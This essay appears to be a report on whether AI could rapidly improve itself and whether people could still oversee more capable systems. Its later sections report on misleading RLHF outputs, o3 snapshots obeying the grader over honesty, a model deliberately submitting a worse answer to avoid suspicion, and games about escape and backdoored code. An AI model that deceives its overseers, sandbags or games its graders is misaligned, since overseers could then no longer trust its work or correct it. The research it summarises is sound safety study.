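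Some of these forecasts will soon be tested. The filtered model's median for the SAR is February 2027. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", its term for something close to TED-AI, by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this unlikely. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then.

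## What could slow or stop the loop: computing power, harder ideas and work that cannot be scored

Forecasts that superintelligence will soon follow a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) assume that the loop keeps going once AI runs it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that might slow Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic can still buy more chips, and people still lead most of its research. An intelligence explosion lasting months would have to run mostly on chips a company already had, and AI would have to do the parts of research that now depend on human judgment.

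### More researchers, the same chips

An idea for improving AI is of little use until someone has tested it, and the tests run on chips. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research needs both computing power to find out which ideas work and researchers to come up with experiments worth running. If AI gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, research might go hundreds of times faster, or it might only double in speed.

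The answer depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is labour (human and AI together), and γ is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1. If σ is 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, and any extra researchers sit idle. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form of Greenblatt's formula, with weights of 0.45 and 0.55. If σ is above 1, a company can replace experiments with thinking almost without limit.

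This example gives chips and labour equal weight and counts today's amount of each as 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and with the chips fixed the formula becomes F = 2L ÷ (L + 1). Ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the research effort, a hundred times gives 1.98, and no amount of labour gives more than 2. The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's for other values of σ. Its last row uses one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

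| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Cotra's calculation puts the labour uplift at Anthropic today at about tenfold. At that level, elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give almost the same research speed, and nobody can measure that speed precisely enough to tell which is right. At a thousandfold uplift, the two results differ by a factor of four, and with unlimited labour, research speed has a ceiling only if the elasticity is 0.8. The present speed-up is therefore poor evidence about whether chips would limit a much larger one.

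The ceilings also depend on the weights. If computing power has a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the ceilings rise from 2 to 4 and from 16 to 256.

Progress continues even after research effort reaches a ceiling. Suppose r, the returns to research, is 1, software efficiency has been tripling every year, and automation suddenly raises effort to 16 times its old level and holds it there. The first doubling of efficiency then takes about three weeks, the second takes six, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, because ideas get harder to find while effort stays the same. Five doublings take 21 months. If effort could only reach twice its old level, they would take fourteen years. So progress could be dramatic for a few months even if a shortage of chips prevents an explosion.

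Whitfill and Wu reach the same conclusion more formally. If σ is below 1, an explosion with a fixed number of chips requires ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers would have caused one anyway. They find this fairly implausible.

### Two answers from one set of data

Whitfill and Wu, who later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying enough extra computing power per researcher to raise its share of their spending, then computing power and researchers are substitutes. This method gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that a shortage of chips would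 not stop the loop.

But the models these companies were trying to improve also grew enormously, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. So Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting only how many experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its best models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and this time they estimated σ at −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

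Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, and the data are too weak to decide. They had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, the number of experiments is the ratio of research computing to training computing, so assuming a constant ratio also holds constant the number of experiments, which is what they wanted to study. They acknowledge that the one-third estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%.

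The optimistic version is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. But even at 0.89, with equal weights, the ceiling is more than 300 times today's research effort, so an explosion could go a very long way before reaching it. Chips are a serious obstacle to an explosion within months only if σ is well below 1.

AI researchers might also get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Human researchers already learn from small experiments this way, and Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to do so doesn't change whether an explosion happens. An ability that kept improving would change it, because the same chips would yield more and more useful experiments. The AI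 Futures Project includes this ability in what it calls research taste, so whether chips limit progress depends partly on AI's judgment.

But AI labour also runs on chips. According to figures Patel quotes, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. A chip that is running an automated researcher isn't running an experiment at the same time. "Unlimited labour" in the table is therefore an optimistic assumption, although better software would let each chip run more automated researchers.

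Anthropic's recent experience may be an example of this bottleneck. Tadepalli thinks the company gave its more productive researchers more computing power, and he calculates that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If he is right, part of the speed-up came from extra chips, which nobody could add quickly enough during an intelligence explosion lasting months. He also concludes that limits on research computing would regulate AI more effectively than METR's attribution of the speed-up to AI would suggest.

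### What Anthropic says about chips

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Outsiders had usually assumed that training these models took more operations.

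Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, expects that progress may keep speeding up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Neither of them thinks chips have stopped mattering. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final models with little computing power because it ran a huge number of experiments first. Still, small final runs weaken the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's argument, because experiments close to that size also need less computing power.

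Kaplan's figures also affect the estimates of r. If outsiders overestimated the computing power behind recent Claude models, they underestimated how much software contributed to those models' abilities. Correcting this would raise estimates of software progress, and therefore of r, at least for Anthropic.

A different finding would lower them. Many improvements in AI software work better the more computing power a company uses. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which measured this effect for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In small training runs of about 10^15 operations, the transformer needed about a sixth of the computing power of the older design it replaced. At 10^17 operations it needed a 28th, and at the scale of 2017, when researchers introduced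 it, perhaps a 91st. Companies could increase the advantage by training larger models, without discovering anything new.

According to that paper, software for the first stage of training became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, nearly all from the transformer, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. An explosion on a fixed set of chips would not get the extra gains that came from larger runs. Since r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, halving efficiency growth also halves r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.89 to just under 1, so progress would no longer accelerate.

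Forethought thinks the finding could also support the opposite conclusion. Each increase in scale may open up improvements that nobody could have noticed before. If researchers have barely explored the ones that today's chips opened up, automated researchers could find a great deal without any new chips. The measurements also cover only the first stage of training, while the biggest recent gains came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Forethought suspects that this also works better at scale, but nobody has measured by how much.

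### Harder ideas and the missing explosion

In most industries, research has needed ever more effort to keep progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Growth models of AI already account for it through the parameter r, so the disagreement is about how quickly AI ideas get harder to find and whether AI labour grows quickly enough to compensate.

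The futurist Ramez Naam, who predicted the fall in the price of solar power, thinks the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), published in September, he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He accepts that AI helps to improve AI and expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that impressive benchmark scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the data.

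Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures are much closer to the threshold than his. They estimate that each point on the capabilities index makes AI research 9% more productive, while reaching the threshold would take about 15%. By that estimate, the loop falls short by less than a factor of two.

Even so, Naam's figure is not outlandish. If r is 0.5 instead of 1, because past gains depended on growing training runs, the loop would have to be twice as strong to sustain itself. If AI has also made researchers only 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimated, and not four times, as Anthropic's staff reported, the loop would have to be about five times as strong. But if r is 1.89 and the fourfold figure is right, the loop already sustains itself. Reasonable readings of the published evidence therefore range from a loop that already sustains itself to one that falls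 short by a factor at the lower end of Naam's range.

In a report published less than six weeks after Naam's essay, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This contradicts Naam's argument that the data showed no acceleration. It also makes it harder to believe that companies need better AI just to keep progress steady.

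Naam's case for a weak loop still holds, because a doubling of the pace doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff. If Tadepalli is right about research computing, even the doubling took extra resources, roughly as Naam would expect. Naam wrote that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needed better data.

### Does AI research have a score?

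AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Patel expects this to carry over to AI research, where companies can test whether a method works. His favourite example is the transformer. By 2017 many researchers already knew about attention, the mechanism at its centre, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found the most important design of the decade. This is easier to see in hindsight, because we already know which combination worked.

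Toby Ord objects that today's systems are learning to automate proof, which is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence they can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks AI research needs new theory even less, since most of its progress over the past fifteen years involved very little.

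Cindy Wu (not the economist Cheryl Wu, who worked with Whitfill) raised a harder objection on X. She wrote that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game. When people optimize a measure hard enough, it often stops tracking what they cared about. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem, and someone then has to notice and write better tests.

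Patel replied that good measures of general progress already exist. He suggested testing how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. His main example was pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before and can be computed without human judgment.

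Kaplan's data from the following month show how misleading this measure can be. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for the difference in both cases, so a system that optimized only the loss would have missed some of the largest gains of recent years.

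A measure can also improve without much else improving. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but progress in its models' capabilities has not sped up by nearly as much. Comparisons of loss between companies are rough because they measure it on different texts, but this comparison is within one company. Researchers don't agree on why the gap exists. It is what we would expect if Wu's objection is right, and it is a reason not to treat faster progress on one score as faster progress overall.

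Patel also replies that an automated researcher may not need a perfect measure. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. Reasoning models were first developed on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same methods now help in many other fields. If improvements usually spread like this, an automated researcher could work on narrow measures and still produce more general AI.

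Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies build language models, is less confident about this. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he agrees with three researchers Patel interviewed that current methods solve problems people know how to state, but generalize much less well to harder problems whose answers can only be partly checked. He considers the progress in mathematics an exception.

Wu also asked where the data would come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and the generation of synthetic text. AI researchers can do both without knowing much about any other field, so an automated AI researcher presumably could too.

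This answers only part of the question, because Wu was asking about the tasks and tests used to teach a model what counts as good work, and better filtering doesn't supply those. Public datasets don't include the material that companies buy from experts, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of how much companies spend on it. Forethought also cites a paper in which filtering helped small training runs but harmed large enough ones.

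Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of AI development that take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with those that take many, such as new network designs. Gains from the first kind of work may also run out sooner. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, no researcher, human or AI, can make it more than twice as efficient.

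### How AI does on real research

AI companies publish some results on how well their models do research, and Cunningham and colleagues found them mixed. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but they solve few complex debugging problems. It is also hard to tell what these scores mean for the loop, because benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real language model.

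Evidence about AI's research taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's. High ratings don't prove that the ideas work, however. Trehan and Chopra found in a 2026 study that AI had weaknesses in both taste and execution.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues have also found limits in the creativity and judgment of AI agents doing open-ended research. He thinks AI could soon overcome these limits, but in response to Anthropic's graph of how much research Claude leads, he argues that even fully automating tasks wouldn't make progress explode. He says AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify, but people will still do the essential work in between, which is hard to formalize. He points to software engineering, where AI now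 writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are much better off. He also worries that researchers who all use the same few models will end up with the same ideas.

METR's findings count somewhat against this. Anthropic automated much of its coding and its models improved faster, so automating tasks has led to faster progress in at least one company. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, the kind Narayanan expects AI to do well.

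Lambert sees a similar limit inside the research process. He expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but he doesn't expect the same of forming hypotheses or building intuition, because people can absorb new results only a little faster than before. If experiments took half of a researcher's time and nothing else changed, making them ten times faster would make the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. This limit applies as long as people have to understand the research. A company could escape it by letting AI form the hypotheses too, but would then understand less of what its systems were doing.

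### Learning from the world

Lambert calls his view "lossy self-improvement". He argues that companies use thousands of AI agents to keep progress going while each further gain takes exponentially more resources, but too much is lost along the way for progress to explode. He gives three reasons: the research that AI can automate is too narrow, adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, and building a strong model also depends on resources and politics, which AI can do much less to speed up. He doubts, for instance, that companies will keep spending the same share of their growing computing power on research once they answer to shareholders. He concedes that the companies may have made breakthroughs he doesn't know about, and says a fundamental new idea from AI would change his mind.

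Ege Erdil doubts that better software alone could take AI very far. In the debate Patel hosted, he said it was unlikely that a company with a fixed stock of chips, and a roughly fixed amount of data other than what AI generates, could make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave time for companies to build more chips and for AI to gain experience in many kinds of work.

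Daniel Kokotajlo replied that AI's need for so much data is a problem AI research can solve. People learn new jobs from far fewer examples than today's models need, so better learning methods must be possible. He expects automated researchers to find them fairly quickly, after which AI could learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work suggesting that most past improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less of an obstacle.

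Even with better learning methods, AI would still need information and feedback to learn from. Superintelligence, as forecasters define it, covers only cognitive tasks, not physical ones such as folding laundry. But many cognitive jobs, such as running a factory, treating patients or managing a long construction project, depend on knowledge that people gain by doing them. Little of that knowledge is written down, and feedback can take months or years. John Schulman, one of the researchers Lambert discusses, expects AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years, but says spatial and physical fields may take longer.

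AI research needs much less of this experience, because nearly all its experiments run on computers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets better quickly at improving algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, but more slowly at the broader skills that most of the economy needs. In their model, the loop requires only the narrow skills, so it could keep accelerating while progress elsewhere lagged.

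Patel accepts that today's AI is narrow in this sense. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. He also points out that it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated research to produce that much progress again in a single year. If general ability keeps rising along with the narrow skills, the gap between them would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. It is unknown whether another jump of that size would be enough for factories and hospitals.

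### Which objections would prevent what

The table sorts the objections by what they would do to the loop if they turned out to be right.

| If this is true | The loop | The result |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder faster than AI research effort grows (r below 1 on fixed chips) | Fades | A burst of progress at most, unless companies keep adding chips |
| Labour can't replace experiments (σ well below 1) | Stops accelerating at a ceiling | After a burst, progress depends on the supply of chips |
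| Most software gains need larger training runs | Slows down | The explosion waits for new chips |
| AI can't develop good judgment about research | Never closes | No superhuman AI researcher, and people stay the bottleneck |
| AI's scores improve faster than its general ability | May continue | Possibly a superhuman AI researcher, but not general superintelligence |
| Other fields require slow, real-world experience | Continues | A superhuman AI researcher first, and general superintelligence later |

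Of these obstacles, only AI's lack of judgment would prevent a superhuman AI researcher altogether, and it is also the one that better AI is most likely to remove. Narayanan found such limits in today's agents but accepts that they could disappear in the near future. The limits on chips and ideas would last longer, because they apply however good AI researchers become. Measurements of these two limits are also the least reliable.

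The claim about months could be wrong even if the loop only slows down. Making and installing new chips takes longer than a few months, and so does gaining experience in most professions. If superintelligence requires either, it could still arrive within a few years of a superhuman AI researcher, but not within a few months.

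## Whether people could still judge what more capable systems do

Even a loop that runs for a while could make AI more capable than the people who supervise it. Developers control today's models largely by judging their work. During training, they reward answers that a person or a program has marked as good. Before release, they test the model and decide whether the results are good enough. After release, they watch what it does and step in when something looks wrong.

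The fourth step of the argument is that people could lose the ability to tell good work from bad before they realise it. Training, testing and oversight all depend on this ability. If people misjudge a model's work, training rewards the wrong behaviour and the model passes tests it should have failed. Nobody raises an alarm, because the people who should do so rely on the same judgements. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable systems on some high-stakes tasks, and is particularly concerned about systems that carry out AI research.

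People may be unable to judge a more capable system's work because it is too difficult, because there is too much of it to read, or because training has shaped it to look good to reviewers. More time and more reviewers help with the first two problems but much less with the third, because work shaped this way can fool all of them in the same way.

### A proof and a research plan

Some work is far too difficult for most people to produce but still easy to check. For example, the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A fairly small program checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust Claude or even follow its reasoning. People do have to confirm that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a much smaller job. The same program could check a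 Lean proof by a superintelligence.

No such program exists for a research plan. Suppose an AI system advises a company to spend a year on methods for monitoring models' written reasoning, because future models will keep reasoning in words. If the advice is wrong, the company may find out only when a later model stops reasoning in words. It may never find out that another plan would have been better, because it never tried one. The problem is most extreme for plans to make superintelligence safe. The decisive test of such a plan is whether the system behaves well once it could resist correction, and if it doesn't, people may be unable to act on the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks like these, because flawed human judgment lets their errors through.

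In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers reviewed each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used these scores to build a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals, in which an AI model has to predict which proposal a researcher preferred.

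Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. Other researchers would have agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The other models scored about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the order of the models means little. But by August, greater general capability hadn't improved this kind of judgment much.

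The results for people are more worrying. The 92 pairs are the clear cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only those where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Before discussion, across all levels of confidence, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. Discussion didn't raise the overall figure. Only the judgments that people felt strongly confident about after discussion were clearly better than chance, with 68% agreement. Even that agreement doesn't show that the judgments were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones would have worked.

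The study may understate how well people judge proposals. One model wrote all the proposals, so the two in many pairs were probably close in quality. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. Another reader objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals with each other and the models couldn't. One of the study's authors conceded that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the question.

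The models also tended to favour whichever proposal best answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that, but this weakness may be easy to fix. On the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. So models may soon match these researchers, but the researchers often disagree with each other, and matching them wouldn't show that anyone could judge a plan that was beyond all of them.

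### More work than anyone can read

Suppose automated researchers produce 100,000 pieces of work in a month, including code, experiments and reports, and 5% have a serious flaw. People have time to check 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and catch 80% of the flawed ones. Their sample contains about 50 flawed items, so they find about 40 of the 5,000 and miss the other 4,960 or so.

Those 40 are still useful because they show that at least about 4% of the work is flawed, so the company can fix the process or stop it. Random checks are good for measuring average quality but nearly useless when a single flaw matters. If exactly one of the 100,000 items is deliberate sabotage, the reviewers have a 0.8% chance of finding it.

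An obvious remedy is to have another AI system read everything first. Suppose it flags 80% of the flawed items (4,000) and 2% of the sound ones (1,900). If people use their 1,000 checks on flagged items, they find about 540 flaws instead of 40. If the company let the AI reviewer decide by itself, 1,000 flaws would get through. A second AI reviewer of the same quality would reduce this to 200, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two copies of one model would probably miss many of the same flaws.

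AI reviewers may not be good enough to replace people yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Irrelevant details can also sway a model's judgment. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed the probability they gave each by up to 25 percentage points.

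Alignment researchers already face this problem on a small scale. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that produced 1,601 training methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they didn't match. A person can read such a paper much faster than they can repeat the experiment, but they then rely on the AI system to have compared it with the code correctly.

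### Work shaped to please the judge

Companies train many models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters reward answers that look right to them, so training can raise a model's ratings by making its answers right or by making its mistakes harder to see.

Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They hired people to judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using questions about long texts and programming problems, which have answers that can be checked. After RLHF, people approved of more answers, but the answers weren't correct more often. On items that both versions got wrong, people accepted the wrong answers more often after RLHF, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs, even though nobody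 had told the model to mislead them.

That model was far weaker than today's, and the judges had only a few minutes per answer. But the same pressure exists wherever training relies on a fallible judge, including an AI judge. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he found that most user feedback was negative too.

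A model might also learn to aim at the grader's approval in general, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for high marks behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues got around this by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set implied the opposite. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that ignores its grader should be no more likely to break the promise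 when it believes the grader would approve.

They applied this to snapshots from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | If it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | If it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In the 87% case, the model followed its grader over the preference it attributed to its own developers. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral habits, such as choosing between two equivalent code styles. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader there too, although the trend varied between evaluations. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards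 the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The o3 snapshots had received no safety training, so these rates don't describe any publicly available model. The upward trend matters more, because pleasing the grader works in almost every training environment. Longer and more varied training therefore makes a model more likely to learn this strategy. Safety training may not remove it, because a model that correctly predicts what the safety tests reward will pass them. That model could still behave differently when it predicts that it isn't being graded.

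Models sometimes make this kind of calculation openly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Developers knew this because the model wrote down its reasoning, which models don't always do. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but did what the grader would reward in 39–42%.

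### Giving the judge help

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. The simplest is critique. A person who would never find an error in a long program may recognize it once someone points to the line. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on summaries of texts and found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also found signs that models may detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques, which is a serious problem if hiding flaws serves the model's own goals.

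In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method that gives the critic an incentive to point out flaws. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each is rewarded only if it convinces the judge. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that honesty wins even when both debaters are much more capable than the judge.

In an interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in June, Irving explained the idea with an example from American politics. As majority leader of the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson could decide when to call a vote, so he watched the chamber and waited until enough opponents had left. The other senators lacked Johnson's skill, but they could still have changed the rule if an equally skilled opponent had told them what he was doing.

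The example also shows that debate requires the second expert to be a real opponent. Two copies of one model might do better by cooperating to fool the judge. Debate also works only if the judge can follow the decisive point once a debater raises it. A dispute about whether a research plan will work in two years may contain no such point.

### How far a weaker judge can reach

Another approach relies on abilities the stronger model already has. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, many of them wrongly, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. The small model stood in for people and GPT-4 for a superintelligence. GPT-4 did much better than the small model rather than simply copying its mistakes, apparently because it could already do the tasks and needed the labels only to identify which task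 to do. It performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method let it give confident answers that differed from the labels.

So the stronger model lost some of its ability but was not limited to its teacher's level. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires. GPT-4 had also learned from huge amounts of text in which people did tasks like these correctly, and no such text exists for tasks that nobody can do. A more capable student may also work out what mistakes its teacher makes and learn to reproduce them, as a reward-seeker would.

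Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an adversary, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. They used Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

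G is the overseer's rating at the game and H is the adversary's. The overseer wins half the time against an adversary with an equal rating, and one game in eleven against an adversary rated 400 points higher. But a model that is 400 points stronger in general may have a larger or smaller advantage at a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability, and used this to calculate how often oversight would succeed against an adversary 400 points stronger in general.

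| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so Debate's 51.7% success rate means the debate barely helped. Random play would almost never win the other games, so Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it worked better. Success fell further as the adversary got stronger.

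Some details are more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. Stronger adversaries did win more often at the backdoor game, but only because their sabotaged programs were more likely to run. Once a backdoor worked, stronger models were no better at hiding it. If these patterns hold, people should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the adversary. But the games were simple, the models are now old, and they were told to play a villain. A system that deceives people for its own reasons might be much better at it.

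The gap in ability could be crossed in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues found that these smaller steps help when the overseer has the advantage against an adversary of equal ability. When the adversary has the advantage, extra steps only add chances to fail. Every step has to succeed, so if each handover has a 10% chance of going permanently and undetectably wrong, the chance that all of them have worked falls below half after seven.

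The length of the fast phase therefore also matters for oversight. Researchers have seven years to make those handovers safer if companies produce one new generation of AI a year, but only seven months if automated research produces one a month. On the faster schedule, they will need AI to do most of the safety work too.

### Letting AI work on alignment

Chen and colleagues tested how well AI agents could reduce misbehaviour in a small open model. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one kind of misbehaviour at a time. The ten kinds included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and check the score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

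The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to suggest a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on, after about six and a half hours on average.

This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can produce promising methods in quantities people can't match. New teams that started from a human idea did no better than teams that chose their own direction.

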